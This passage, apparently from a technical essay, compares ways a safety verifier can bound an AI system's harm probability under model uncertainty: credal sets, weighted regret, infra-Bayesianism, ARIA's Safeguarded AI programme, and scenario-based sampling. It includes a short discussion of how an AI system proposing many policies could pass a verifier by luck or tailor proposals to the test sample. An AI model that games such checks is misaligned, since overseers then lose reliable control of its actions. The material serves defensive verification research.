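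The engineers can make their set rectangular by adding the missing combinations. One of these takes the forecast for a lit lamp from *q* = 0.9 and for a dark lamp from *q* = 0.1. The harm probability is then 0.068 after either reading, so it is also 0.068 beforehand. The verifier now consistently rejects the action at every stage, but the enlarged set no longer preserves the one figure the engineers knew well, the 0.008 from the valve records. For a verifier, losing that figure may be worse than the time inconsistency was.

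### Minimax weighted expected regret

Updating each distribution separately also ignores how well it predicted the evidence. A distribution that gave the logs a probability of one in a million has as much influence afterwards as one that gave them a high probability. Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung addressed this problem in 2012 with *minimax weighted expected regret*. Dalrymple points to their theory as a resource for safety specifications, and lists regret calculations among the operations that a specification language should support.

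The *regret* of an action in a given situation is the difference between its payoff and that of the best available action. Each distribution P in the set has a weight α between 0 and 1, and the largest weight is 1. The rule has three steps:

1. For each distribution, calculate the action's expected regret and multiply it by α.
2. Take the largest of these products as the action's score.
3. Choose the action with the lowest score.

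When new evidence arrives, each distribution is updated by Bayes' rule, and its weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to the evidence. All the weights are then rescaled so that the largest is 1 again.

In the cooling plant example, each of the four models is a member of the set and starts with a weight of 1. Suppose slowing the pumps saves one unit of money and damage costs 100, so slowing them is worthwhile when the probability of harm is below 0.01. Slowing the pumps has a regret of 99 if damage occurs, and refusing to slow them has a regret of 1 if no damage would have occurred.

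| Model | Weight after the logs | Weighted regret of slowing | Weighted regret of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.099 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.198 | 0.498 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.297 | 0.147 |
| 4 | 0.017 | 0.825 | 0.008 |

The largest regret is 0.825 for slowing the pumps and 0.999 for refusing, so the rule accepts the action. Before the logs arrived, model 4 had a weight of 1 and slowing had a regret of 49.5, so the rule would have refused. The rule therefore starts out cautious and becomes less so as evidence accumulates.

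The weights also help in the lamp example. If the wiring is probably correct, a lit lamp is alarming but also unlikely. The lamp lights with probability 0.11 at *q* = 0.9 and 0.89 at *q* = 0.1. With equal starting weights and the same costs, slowing the pumps after the lamp lights has a regret of about 0.80, and refusing to slow them has a regret of about 1. The rule therefore accepts the action, and by symmetry it also does so when the lamp is dark.

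However, this rule no longer tests harm against a fixed limit. It requires damage and lost benefits to be valued on a common scale, and adding an option can change the result, because regret is measured against the best alternative. A regulator who wants to cap the probability of harm would have to set that limit separately.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* for AI safety, starting in 2020. It extends worst-case reasoning over credal sets to agents that learn and make long plans. Its basic object, an *infradistribution*, is in the simplest case a closed convex set of probability distributions. In general, it is a set of pairs (μ, *b*) that satisfies further conditions, where μ is a measure and *b* is a constant. A measure assigns weights to outcomes, as a probability distribution does, but the weights need not add up to 1. To value a plan,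 the theory adds *b* to the plan's expected reward under μ for each pair and takes the smallest result.

The extra terms allow consistent updates without making the set rectangular. An ordinary Bayesian update discards the outcomes that did not happen and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1. An agent that does this separately for each distribution loses track of how probable each distribution made the observation. An infra-Bayesian update leaves the remaining weights unchanged and puts the value of the discarded outcomes into *b*. Any later rescaling applies equally to all the pairs.

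When the verifier evaluates harm instead of reward, it takes the largest value instead of the smallest. Suppose the lamp is lit and the plan is to slow the pumps whatever the lamp shows. For each *q*, the weight on a lit lamp together with a stuck valve is 0.008*q*. The harm that the plan would have caused with a dark lamp, 0.008(1 − *q*), goes into *b*. The sum is 0.008 for every *q*, so the verifier still accepts the plan and keeps the information from the valve records.

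But 0.008 is the risk of the whole plan, calculated before the reading. If the wiring is correct, a lit lamp means the valve is certainly stuck. An operator who sees a lit lamp will probably want to know the current risk, and may not care what would have happened if the lamp had been dark.

Kosoy and Appel also wanted a theory for agents that are much smaller than their environment and so can't contain an exact model of it. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. For example, it might describe how heat moves through the plant but not what the operator will do. The agent can learn that this hypothesis is correct without learning to predict the operator.

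This feature attracted Dalrymple, known online as "davidad", before he joined ARIA's programme. In *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, which he proofread, Kolly and Segerie compare it to modelling share prices. A standard pricing model covers ordinary price movements, but an analyst must also allow for a crash to which nobody can assign a probability. Modellers would likewise no longer need to agree on odds for competing scientific theories. The method doesn't help with possibilities that nobody has thought of. Kolly and Segerie also knew of no one who had run an infra-Bayesian simulation, and they report Kosoy's estimate that only three people fully understood the theory. Both are practical obstacles to a world model that many experts are supposed to audit.

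### Two kinds of uncertainty in Safeguarded AI

ARIA's programme set out to combine probability with Knightian uncertainty in one modelling language. Dalrymple argues that both are needed because some spaces of possibilities have no natural probability measure, and some don't even have a standard notion of size from which to define a uniform distribution. A modeller required to supply probabilities for such a space would have to make them up.

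The guarantees that the programme aims to prove use this combination. In ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024), the first edition of Dalrymple's thesis, a typical guarantee bounds the probability of an outcome for every value of some unknown quantities, without assigning probabilities to those quantities. In the plant, a guarantee might be that for every setting an operator could choose, the probability of damage within an hour is at most 0.01.

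A footnote in the same edition suggests three mathematical constructions as a basis for the language, one of them from infra-Bayesianism. All three combine sets with probabilities, and each is a *monad*, a structure with a rule for chaining uncertain steps. Some versions also represent *partiality*, the possibility that a process never produces a result, by using distributions whose total probability is less than 1.

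In these constructions, the order of the steps can matter, which participants at the programme's first workshop wanted to change. Suppose one of two backup valves has failed, with equal probability for each, and damage occurs if the operator opens the failed one. If the operator has to choose before learning which valve failed, the probability of harm is one half whatever they do. If they choose afterwards, it could be anything from 0 to 1, because the set includes an operator who always opens the failed valve. With ordinary probabilities, two independent steps can be swapped without changing the result, but here the modeller has to specify what the operator knows when choosing.

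The framework represents people like this operator by a set of possible actions because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, an accurate model of human behaviour would itself amount to a human-level AI system. Nobody could audit such a model line by line. A list of the buttons an operator can press is short and readable, and a guarantee that covers the whole list holds whatever the operator decides. The drawback is that the verifier must allow for operators who behave far worse than any real one. In the earlier valve example, it has to assume that the override always happens when the valve sticks.

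### What the programme has produced

In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning part of the programme. Dalrymple expected frontier AI systems to soon have many of the required abilities anyway. The agency moved the £18 million set aside for that part to work on the mathematical toolkit. Dalrymple has since left, and Nora Ammann now directs the programme, which is due to end in late 2027.

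These changes kept the treatment of uncertainty. Ammann describes a progression from deterministic models to probabilistic ones and then to *imprecise* probabilistic ones, the standard term for models that use sets of distributions. She also suggests that fields with uncertain causal structure, such as ecology or macroeconomics, may need richer representations of uncertainty, and that verifiers there might check whether a model is consistent rather than correct.

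So far the work on world models has mostly produced theory. In *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast after his departure, Dalrymple said that a several-hundred-page document on the mathematics of large world models was due in September 2026, and usable tools by the end of 2027. Programmers have begun work on Kolm, a database that checks proofs as people and AI systems add to them. According to ARIA, one of the applications teams has interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

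ARIA's current call for proposals is for teams to build critical software components with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties, under stated assumptions about the attacker. Such a proof typically covers everything the assumptions allow an attacker to do, so it handles Knightian uncertainty without probabilities. This cybersecurity work is useful, but it won't test whether a language combining both kinds of uncertainty is practical for power grids or hospitals.

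### Is an adequate world model workable?

One commenter in an online discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper thinks the plan to build an interpretable infra-Bayesian world model is very likely to be unworkable, even with vast amounts of AI labour. The main objection is that caution helps only if the model already predicts the world well. Suppose an AI system writes software, and the verifier has to block code that contains a *zero-day*, a security flaw unknown to the software's maintainers. If the world model can't distinguish such code from safe code, the upper probability of harm is high for both, and the verifier blocks all code. A model that could distinguish them might need to be nearly as intelligent as the AI system. The commenter also doubts that anyone could prove much about a model that needs too much computation to run.

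A defender of the paper replies that the model only has to predict the variables in the safety specification, and only for outputs that the AI system might produce. For example, engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given magnitude without modelling the Earth's climate. The commenter answers that a variable like human harm can depend on almost anything that happens after the output, so predicting it may be as hard as predicting everything else. The commenter adds that a new kind of world model contributes little where existing methods already work, as they do for bridges, so it would have to let people check things they can't check now. The defender suggests a detailed model of the human body, which could show whether a new chemical is safe to swallow.

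The defender also gives an example from chess, where the rules are much easier to learn than good play. A verifier with a simple model of the rules could prove that a much stronger chess program can't lose within a certain number of moves. Testing the program against human opponents would give a far weaker guarantee, because they might overlook a winning strategy. The example seems to me the best reply to the claim that the model must be about as intelligent as the system it checks. It also shows how a set can help, since the proof covers every legal move by the opponent without predicting which one they will choose.

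However, the rules of chess allow an opponent only a few dozen moves in most positions, while no such rules limit what people might do after reading an AI system's advice. If the set includes every possible reaction, almost any message has an upper probability of harm close to 1. If someone removes reactions from the set, the guarantee depends on that person's judgement of human behaviour. The objection is therefore much stronger for AI systems that act through people than for those that control pumps or write small programs with precise specifications.

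Dalrymple's later position is compatible with this. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, he expects world models to work for infrastructure because the relevant scientific laws are short and well tested, although auditing them might take many thousands of scientists. He would restrict the approach to applications where people can reliably check the specification. He also wants each problem to have a single correct answer, so that an untrusted AI system can't hide anything in its choice between solutions. He roughly estimates that such tasks account for 5 to 12 per cent of GDP.

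## Checking a random sample of models: the scenario approach

The last of the five rules, checking a random sample of models, is called the *scenario approach*. Badings and colleagues use it to bound the *satisfaction probability*, which is the probability that a randomly drawn model meets the specification. When models of the cooling plant are drawn from the posterior, this probability is 0.90, the combined weight of models 1 and 2.

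The verifier needs independent draws, but not a formula for their distribution. Weather records, a simulator or a posterior could all supply the draws. The unknown quantities can depend on each other in any way. In the example of the drone and two gaps, each draw fixes one probability of west wind for both gaps, so the impossible crash probability of 0.81 never arises. The bound applies to models drawn from the same distribution, which may differ from the conditions the system later meets.

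### Origins in robust control

Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi set out the method for control engineers in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (2006). Suppose an engineer is tuning an autopilot that must keep an aircraft stable at every payload and air density. Each combination of payload and density constrains the design, and there are infinitely many combinations. The scenario approach draws *N* of them at random and finds the best design that keeps the aircraft stable at all *N*.

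The design may still violate constraints that nobody drew. Campi and Simone Garatti bounded their share in 2008. Let *F*(*k*, *N*, ε) be the probability of at most *k* failures in *N* independent trials, each of which fails with probability ε. If the design has *d* adjustable numbers, the probability that it violates more than a share ε of all constraints is at most

*F*(*d* − 1, *N*, ε).

The theorem requires each constraint to be convex in the design variables, which roughly means that a mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. It holds for a distribution of any shape. More design variables weaken the guarantee because they let the design fit the particular sample more closely.

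Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs*, applied the method to Markov decision processes. They note that in general no algorithm can compute the satisfaction probability exactly, even when the distribution over models is known. Badings and colleagues' paper revises this work, correcting a technical error in the theorem for samples that fail and giving a tighter bound when every sample passes.

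### The worst of *N* sampled models

In the simplest case, the policy is fixed and the only adjustable number is the harm probability the verifier reports, which is the highest among *N* sampled models. How many of the models that were not sampled might have a higher harm probability?

Imagine all the models in order of harm probability, and call the most harmful share ε of them the top group. If more than a share ε of the models are worse than the reported value, then every sample must have missed the top group. One sample misses it with probability 1 − ε, and all *N* samples miss it with probability (1 − ε)^*N*. Setting this equal to 1 − *b*, where *b* is the desired confidence, gives the result: with confidence *b*, the share of models at or below the reported value is at least

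(1 − *b*)^(1/*N*).

Badings and colleagues illustrate the formula with a small Markov chain that has one unknown parameter, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. In ten draws, the highest probability of reaching the target state was 0.142. We can therefore be 90 per cent confident that at least 79.4 per cent of parameter values give a probability of 0.142 or less. At 99 per cent confidence, the share falls to 63.1 per cent. With 100 draws, the shares would be 97.7 and 95.5 per cent, although the highest value would probably rise too.

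A safety verifier usually has a limit fixed in advance. The same formula applies if every sampled model meets that limit, because if the satisfaction probability were below some level *c*, all *N* samples would pass with a probability of less than *c*^*N*. To show that the satisfaction probability is at least *c*, the verifier therefore needs

*N* ≥ ln(1 − *b*) / ln *c*

passing samples.

| Required share of models | 90% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
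|---|---|---|
| 99% | 230 | 688 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 6,905 |

Raising the confidence level takes few extra samples, because the number of samples depends on confidence only through a logarithm. Increasing coverage takes many more: cutting the uncovered share of models to a tenth requires ten times as many samples.

### What a hundred draws can miss

Suppose the cooling plant's engineers draw 100 models from the posterior. Model 4, under which slow pumping causes damage half the time, has a weight of 0.01. The probability that all 100 draws miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. In that case, the highest harm probability in the sample would almost certainly be 0.02, from model 3. The engineers could then report with 90 per cent confidence that models with a harm probability of at most 0.02 hold at least 97.7 per cent of the posterior weight. This is true, since the actual figure is 99 per cent,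 but the remaining 1 per cent is model 4, the most dangerous model.

Finding model 4 with 95 per cent probability takes 299 draws. If its weight were one in a million, it would take about three million. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to find rare disasters, unless the verifier draws dangerous models more often and corrects for it.

The guarantee also doesn't limit how harmful the uncovered models are. It would be the same whether the probability of harm under model 4 was 0.03 or 1, so a bound on overall harm has to add an allowance for the uncovered share.

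The plant's engineers don't need to sample because they can add up four weights. Sampling becomes useful when the list of models is infinite or the posterior is hard to integrate, as in Polgreen and colleagues' method. Samples from a posterior support a claim about what the engineers should believe, while samples from weather records support a claim about how often something happens, without needing a prior.

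### When some of the samples fail

A verifier with a fixed limit will often find that a few sampled models exceed it. Suppose 2 of 10 fail. Badings and colleagues handle this by discarding the failures and treating the worst remaining value as the threshold. The number of discarded samples depends on the draw, so they make the bound hold for every possible number at once by dividing the permitted error among *N* cases. With *k* failures, their lower bound on the satisfaction probability is the value of *c* that solves

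*F*(*k*, *N*, 1 − *c*) = (1 − *b*) / *N*.

For 2 failures in 10, this gives 0.388 at 90 per cent confidence.

The division is unnecessary when the limit is fixed before sampling. Each model then passes or fails independently with the same probability, so the number of failures has a binomial distribution and the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, introduced earlier for transition probabilities, applies directly. The bound is the solution of the same equation with 1 − *b* on the right, which is about 0.55. If the satisfaction probability were 0.55, there would be a 10 per cent chance of two or fewer failures.

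| Sampled models | Failures | Confidence | Badings and colleagues | Exact binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 90% | 0.388 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 2 | 99% | 0.282 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 20 | 90% | 0.654 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 20 | 99% | 0.622 | 0.69 |

Both bounds are valid, but a verifier using the looser one may reject a policy that the same data would justify accepting. The difference between the bounds shrinks as the sample grows.

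### Why the model's size doesn't matter

None of these formulas contains the number of states, transitions or unknown parameters. Checking a model of any size produces either one number, the harm probability, or one verdict, pass or fail, and the statistics concern only the distribution of these results. Similarly, the number of people needed for an opinion poll hardly depends on the size of the country.

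The drone model in Cubuktepe and colleagues' paper has 266,880 states and 2,500 parameters. To show 99.9 per cent coverage at 99.9 per cent confidence, the verifier would need 6,905 passing samples, the same number as for a smaller model. Methods that divide the parameter space into regions and check each one are impractical with this many parameters. Badings and colleagues report that one of the leading methods of this kind can't handle more than tens of parameters.

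Checking each sample takes longer for a larger model. Badings and colleagues tested two versions of a circuit built from unreliable gates. A thousand samples took about 4 seconds for the version with 35,112 states and about 157 seconds for the one with 865,592. With 25,000 samples of the smaller version, raising the confidence level barely lowered the bound. The researchers could be 97.5 per cent confident that at least 0.733 of the parameter values violated the specification, and 99.99 per cent confident that at least 0.7327 did.

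Sample size is independent of model size only because the verifier is checking a design that is already fixed. If it also used the same samples to tune ten numbers in a controller, Campi and Garatti's theorem would require about 22,650 samples instead of 6,905. A neural network has millions of weights, so tuning them under the theorem would require far too many samples, even if the problem were convex.

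### The drone study

Badings and colleagues' main case study is the drone that carries a load across a valley. The model is a three-dimensional grid in which the drone can move in six directions. The wind may push it one cell off course, with a probability that depends on wind speed. The model has about 10,000 states and 900 random parameters, which describe how the weather changes during the day and how it affects each zone of the valley. The specification requires the drone to reach its target safely with a probability of at least 0.9.

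The researchers compared three distributions over the weather. The first was uniform. The second made weather that pushed the drone north twice as likely as weather that pushed it in any other direction, and the third did the same for westward wind. They also applied the method to the opposite specification, which gives an upper bound on the satisfaction probability.

| Weather | Lower bound on share of days | Upper bound on share of days |
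|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.906 | 0.946 |
| More northward wind | 0.770 | 0.832 |
| More westward wind | 0.768 | 0.831 |

Each bound holds with 99.99 per cent confidence. Lowering the confidence to 90 per cent would raise the first lower bound only from 0.906 to 0.911. The paper gives the sample size as 1,000 in one place and 5,000 in another, but only 5,000 fits the width of these ranges. Sampling and checking 5,000 models took 9.5 minutes. At this sample size, using the exact binomial bound would raise the first lower bound only from 0.906 to about 0.912.

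The results involve two probabilities, one across days and one across flights on a given day. On at least 90.6 per cent of days, the drone can achieve a success rate of 90 per cent or more, so even on those days it may fail one flight in ten.

### A new policy for each model, or one for all

The study assumes that the operators observe the weather each morning and choose the best policy for it. The satisfaction probability is therefore the share of days on which *some* policy is good enough. It doesn't show that one policy works on all those days.

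Suppose the wind blows from the west on half of days and from the east on the rest. A drone must pass to the left of a tower in a west wind and to the right in an east wind, or it crashes. A safe policy exists every day, so the satisfaction probability is 1. But a drone that can't tell which wind is blowing crashes half the time if it always takes the same side.

A verifier can avoid this problem by checking one particular policy under every sampled model. The problem also disappears if the specification limits the probability of harm under every possible policy, which is the standard meaning of an upper limit in an MDP. That requirement is far stricter, because it must hold even for the worst policy, which might fly straight into the tower.

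In *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023) draw *N* models and search for the single policy with the best worst-case performance across them, without knowing which model is true. They compare three kinds of policy.

A *deterministic* policy prescribes one action in each state. A simple way to find one is to take the lowest and highest value of each transition probability in the sample and solve the resulting interval MDP. This is again pessimistic, as with other rectangular sets, because it allows for a wind that pushes the drone left into some obstacles and right into others.

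A *mixed* policy picks a deterministic policy at random at the start and keeps to it. Finding the best mixed policy amounts to solving a game against an adversary who picks one of the sampled models. The number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states, and 20 states with 4 actions each give about a trillion. In the experiments, this method ran out of time on every model except a toy one.

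A *behavioural* policy randomises afresh in each state. Rickard and colleagues propose finding one by *subgradient ascent*:

1. Start with a policy that picks every action with equal probability.
2. Evaluate it under all the sampled models and find the one under which it performs worst.
3. Change the action probabilities slightly in the direction that improves performance under that model.
4. Adjust them so that they are valid probabilities again, and go back to step 2 with a smaller step size.

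The guarantee for the final policy depends on the number of *support samples*, the sampled models whose removal would change the solution. If a policy balances two dangerous winds against each other, those two are support samples, but a mild wind that could be removed without changing the policy is not. A policy with few support samples is fitted less closely to the particular sample, and a later theorem by Garatti and Campi gives it a better bound. The verifier counts the support samples after solving the problem, so the bound isn't known in advance.

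### How the two kinds of guarantee compare

Rickard and colleagues tested the methods on the drone with 200 sampled models and a confidence of 99.999 per cent. Each method produced a success probability and a bound on the share of weather conditions in which the drone would fall short of it. The researchers then measured this share on new draws, first with the weather known to the drone and then with it hidden. For the uniform weather distribution they found the following:

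| Method | Success probability | Bound on share falling short | Observed share, weather known | Observed share, weather hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New policy for each model | 0.301 | 0.056 | 0.003 | 0.749 |
| Interval MDP | 0.065 | 1 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| One behavioural policy | 0.195 | 0.245 | 0.077 | 0.089 |

When the drone had to use a policy made for different weather, the first method missed its target about three-quarters of the time, though its stated bound was 5.6 per cent. The theorem behind that bound applies only if the operators know the weather and can compute a new policy before each flight. The single policy stayed within its bound in both tests. It achieved three times the success probability of the interval MDP, whose bound of 1 guarantees nothing. That bound is so weak because nearly every sample supplies an extreme value for some transition and so counts as support.

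The single policy also has drawbacks. Its success probability is 0.195, lower than the 0.301 available to operators who know the weather. It took about 24 hours to compute, compared with 16 minutes for the first method. The guarantee assumes that the algorithm has found the unique best policy, but only experiments support the claim that it converges. A search that stopped early could miscount the support samples.

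The verifier could avoid that last difficulty by testing the finished policy on 200 fresh models. The policy would not depend on this new sample, so the one-variable formula would apply. However the policy had been found, the formula would bound at 0.056 the share of models on which it does worse than on the worst of the 200. The test would require extra samples, and the worst result among them might be lower than 0.195.

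### Environments seen only through trajectories

All the methods so far assume that the verifier knows each sampled model exactly. In practice, the verifier may be able to sample an environment, for example by taking a drone out on a new day, but learn about it only by recording flights. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) extends the scenario approach to this situation. Error then arises both because the sample contains only some of the possible environments and because the recorded runs, or *trajectories*, reveal each sampled environment only approximately.

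Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a number of environments and divide them into a training set and a verification set.
2. Learn one policy from the training set. This can be done by merging learned interval MDPs, or with *robust meta reinforcement learning*, which trains a policy to do well in the worst of many environments.
3. Record trajectories in each verification environment and use the counts to build an interval MDP that contains the true model with probability at least 1 − γ. The policy's worst-case performance in this interval MDP is a lower bound on its true performance there.
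4. Report the lowest of these bounds as the guaranteed performance, together with a bound ε on the share of environments in which the policy would do worse.

The last step has to allow for wrong intervals. With 300 verification environments and γ = 0.0001, all the lower bounds are correct together with a probability of only about 0.97. That already falls short of an overall confidence of 99 per cent. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore allow up to *j* of the bounds to be wrong and count those environments as failures. The value of ε comes from

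*F*(*j*, *N*, γ) − *b* = *F*(*j*, *N*, ε).

The left side is the probability that at most *j* bounds are wrong, minus the required confidence *b*. This difference is the error available for the random draw of environments. The verifier can try several values of *j* and keep the one that gives the smallest ε.

A second version discards the *k* worst environments, with *k* chosen in advance, in return for a higher performance guarantee. If the environments were known exactly, its formula would become the exact binomial bound, *F*(*k*, *N*, ε) = 1 − *b*, without the division by *N* that Badings and colleagues use.

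### Results on unseen environments

Schnitzer and colleagues tested their method on six standard problems, including the drone, an aircraft avoiding a collision and a data-transfer protocol. They used 300 verification environments for most problems and 150 for the protocol, with up to a million trajectories in each. The overall confidence was 99 per cent.

For the drone, the true success probability in the worst verification environment was 0.7110, and the method guaranteed 0.7100. The bound on the share of environments below this level was 0.027. If the environments had been known exactly, the one-variable formula would have given 0.015, so the second source of error nearly doubled the bound.

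| Discarded environments | Bound on share falling short | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.052 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.075 | 0.057 |

Most of the gap between 0.027 and 0.003 is unavoidable. The lower figure is an average, since a new environment is worse than all of 300 earlier ones about once in 301 draws. The higher figure is a bound that has to hold for 99 per cent of possible samples, including many unlucky ones.

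The guaranteed performance was also close to the true value in the other five problems. This depends on the huge number of trajectories. With fewer trajectories, the bound on the share of bad environments would stay the same, but the intervals would be wider and the guaranteed performance lower. A million flights on each of 300 days is possible only in a simulator, and the guarantee then covers the simulator's environments. Knowing in advance which transitions were certain or shared a parameter also reduced the number of unknown transitions.

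The main advantage of this method for AI systems is that the guarantee doesn't depend on how the policy was produced. The policy can be a neural network with millions of weights, because the verification environments played no part in its training. The verifier needs only a sound lower bound on the policy's performance in each environment. If the interval MDP is too hard to build, statistical model checking can provide this bound.

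However, the guarantee covers only one policy, chosen before the verification. An AI system that kept proposing policies would eventually find one that passed by luck, whereas a worst-case bound holds however many policies are searched. If the verifier plans to test up to 1,000 policies on the same sample, it can divide the permitted chance of error among them. Showing 99.9 per cent coverage at 99.9 per cent confidence would then take 13,809 exactly known models instead of 6,905. This correction is enough if the AI system learns only that its earlier proposals failed. If it also learns which models they failed on, it can tailor the next policy to the sample, so the verifier needs a fresh sample.

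### Approximating the whole function

The methods above reduce each sampled model to a single value or verdict. Liu, Turrini and colleagues (2023), in *Scenario Approach for Parametric Markov Models*, instead use the samples to estimate how the harm probability depends on the unknown parameters. For a Markov chain, this dependence is a fraction of two polynomials. In one of their small examples, with parameters *p* and *q*, the probability of reaching the target is

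*q*² / (*q* + 2*p* − 2*pq*).

For larger chains, the polynomials can have such high degrees that computing them is impractical. Liu and colleagues replace the fraction with a simple polynomial. They draw parameter values, compute the true probability at each, and find the polynomial whose largest error over the sample is as small as possible. This largest error is the *margin*, λ. Finding this polynomial is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

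The result is *probably approximately correct* (PAC): with a chosen confidence, the polynomial is within λ of the true function for at least a share 1 − ε of parameter values. A quadratic polynomial in two parameters has six coefficients, so there are seven adjustable numbers including the margin. By Campi and Garatti's theorem, covering 99 per cent of parameter values at 99 per cent confidence takes about 1,450 samples, compared with 459 for a single threshold.

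In return, the verifier gets a formula that it can plot, average or search for dangerous values. If the polynomial plus λ is below the permitted harm probability throughout some region, so is the true harm probability, except possibly at the uncovered parameter values. These values make up at most a share ε of the whole parameter space, but they could all lie in that region. A smooth polynomial fitted to random points might miss a narrow peak in the harm probability.

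Liu and colleagues' tool found approximations for more benchmark problems than the established tools PRISM and Storm could solve exactly. Its approximations were also much more accurate than those from a Taylor expansion, the usual way to approximate a function near one point. In some cases the overall error was hundreds of times smaller.

Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, cover systems with actions as well. The best policy can change with the parameter values, so the exact function has many pieces. Their method solves each sampled model under its own best policy and fits one polynomial to the results. A guarantee about reaching a goal therefore again assumes that the operators know the parameters. The method can also use statistical model checking when the sampled models are black boxes.

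Chi and colleagues add a search for the parameter values that give the highest or lowest result. A verifier could use this to look for the most dangerous conditions, which random draws may miss. The search algorithm, DIRECT, repeatedly divides the parameter space into boxes and concentrates on the promising ones while still exploring the rest. In tests on 2,997 benchmark problems, versions of DIRECT solved fewer than the existing scenario-based optimiser. On the problems that both solved, the DIRECT versions were usually faster and often found slightly better values, mostly within the PAC margin.

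The paper also bounds how far the value found can be from the true optimum, but only if the function has a known limit on how steeply it can change. Without such a limit, a very narrow peak could lie between the points the algorithm checks.

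## How much useful action each choice gives up

The rules in the previous sections give different verdicts on slowing the cooling plant's pumps, even though they start from the same four models. To see how long the differences last, suppose we collect more logs and each new set favours the models in the same ratios as the first. The table shows the harm probability calculated under each rule; the limit is 0.01.

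| Rule | One set of logs | Two sets | Three sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.5, reject | 0.5, reject | 0.5, reject |
| Posterior, 5% contaminated | 0.033, reject | 0.027, reject | 0.026, reject |
| Plausible set, δ = 0.03 | 0.5, reject | 0.02, reject | 0.004, accept |
| Plausible set, δ = 0.05 | 0.02, reject | 0.02, reject | 0.004, accept |
| Prior, 5% contaminated | 0.0096, accept | 0.0021, accept | 0.0014, accept |
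| Posterior average | 0.0086, accept | 0.0020, accept | 0.0014, accept |

The plausible set and the average give different results at first because the logs have not yet excluded model 3. More evidence removes this difference, but it can't remove the difference between the average and the first two rules in the table, because neither of those rules can give a value below the limit while model 4 is on the list.

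The scenario approach gives a share of models instead of a probability of harm. Models within the limit hold 90 per cent of the weight after one set of logs and 98 per cent after two. With enough samples, a verifier that requires 95 per cent coverage would therefore reject the action after the first set and accept it after the second.

### Measuring conservatism

A verifier is conservative if it rejects truly safe actions, meaning those whose harm probability under the true model is within the limit. Conservatism can be measured by the share of these actions that the verifier rejects, or by the reward lost compared with a verifier that knows the true model. Neither measure is very informative without the share of unsafe actions that the verifier accepts, since a verifier that accepts everything never rejects a safe action.

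Suppose 1,000 plants each have logs like the first set, and the posterior weights match the actual shares. Model 1 is then true at 600 plants, model 2 at 300, model 3 at 90 and model 4 at 10. As before, slowing the pumps saves one unit of money and damage costs 100.

| Verifier | Plants that slow their pumps | Expected number damaged | Net saving | Loss against full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
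| Knows the true model | 900 | 1.8 | 720 | 0 |
| Posterior average | 1,000 | 8.6 | 140 | 580 |
| Worst case or plausible set | 0 | 0 | 0 | 720 |

The logs look the same at every plant, so no rule can tell the 900 safe plants from the other 100. The strict rules therefore reject every safe action along with the unsafe ones, while averaging accepts them all. Averaging does better financially, but if damage cost more than 116 units, it would do worse than leaving the pumps alone. Information that helped identify the unsafe plants would be worth far more here than a better rule.

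### The price of robustness

When there are many unknown quantities, a verifier can sometimes reduce the loss without new data, as Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim showed in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). The "price" is the performance given up for protection against uncertainty. They start by observing that many uncertain quantities rarely all take their worst values at once.

Each quantity has a range around its expected value, and the designer chooses a budget Γ. The design must satisfy its constraint whenever at most Γ of the quantities are at their worst. A budget of 0 ignores the uncertainty, and a budget equal to the number of quantities, *n*, gives the ordinary worst case. If the deviations are independent and symmetric, the probability of violating the constraint is at most

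exp(−Γ² / 2*n*).

Suppose an AI system decides how many server racks to run in a building whose cooling can remove 1,000 kilowatts of heat. Each rack gives off 10 kilowatts on average, but could give off anywhere from 9 to 11. With a budget of Γ, the system can run *x* racks if 10*x* + Γ is at most 1,000.

| Budget Γ | Racks | Capacity given up | Bound on the probability of overload |
|---|---|---|---|
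| 0 | 100 | 0% | 0.5 (by symmetry) |
| 30 | 97 | 3% | 0.0097 |
| 50 | 95 | 5% | 0.000002 |
| All racks | 90 | 10% | 0 |

Full protection gives up 10 per cent of capacity, but giving up half as much lowers the overload probability to two in a million. The bound holds even if the true values exceed the budget. If each rack were equally likely to give off 9 or 11 kilowatts, about 48 of the 97 would usually give off 11, well over the budget of 30, but the cooler racks would offset them. Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet note that, for uncertainty sets in general, the probability of violating a constraint can be much lower than the probability that the parameters fall outside the set.

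These savings depend on the unknowns being independent. If a surge in demand pushes every rack to 11 kilowatts together, 95 racks give off 1,045 kilowatts and overload the cooling, whatever the formula gives. A budget also saves nothing when there are few unknowns. With fewer than ten, a bound of 1 per cent would require a Γ larger than the number of unknowns. The four-model plant has only one unknown probability, so a budget can't help there.

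### Experiments with cautious and average criteria

Few experiments compare worst-case, percentile and average criteria on the same task, and most measure reward rather than harm. *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared several levels of caution about model uncertainty. One of its tasks was RiverSwim, a chain of 6 or 10 states. The agent starts at the left end, where it can collect a tiny reward of 0.005, and has to travel to the right end for a large one.

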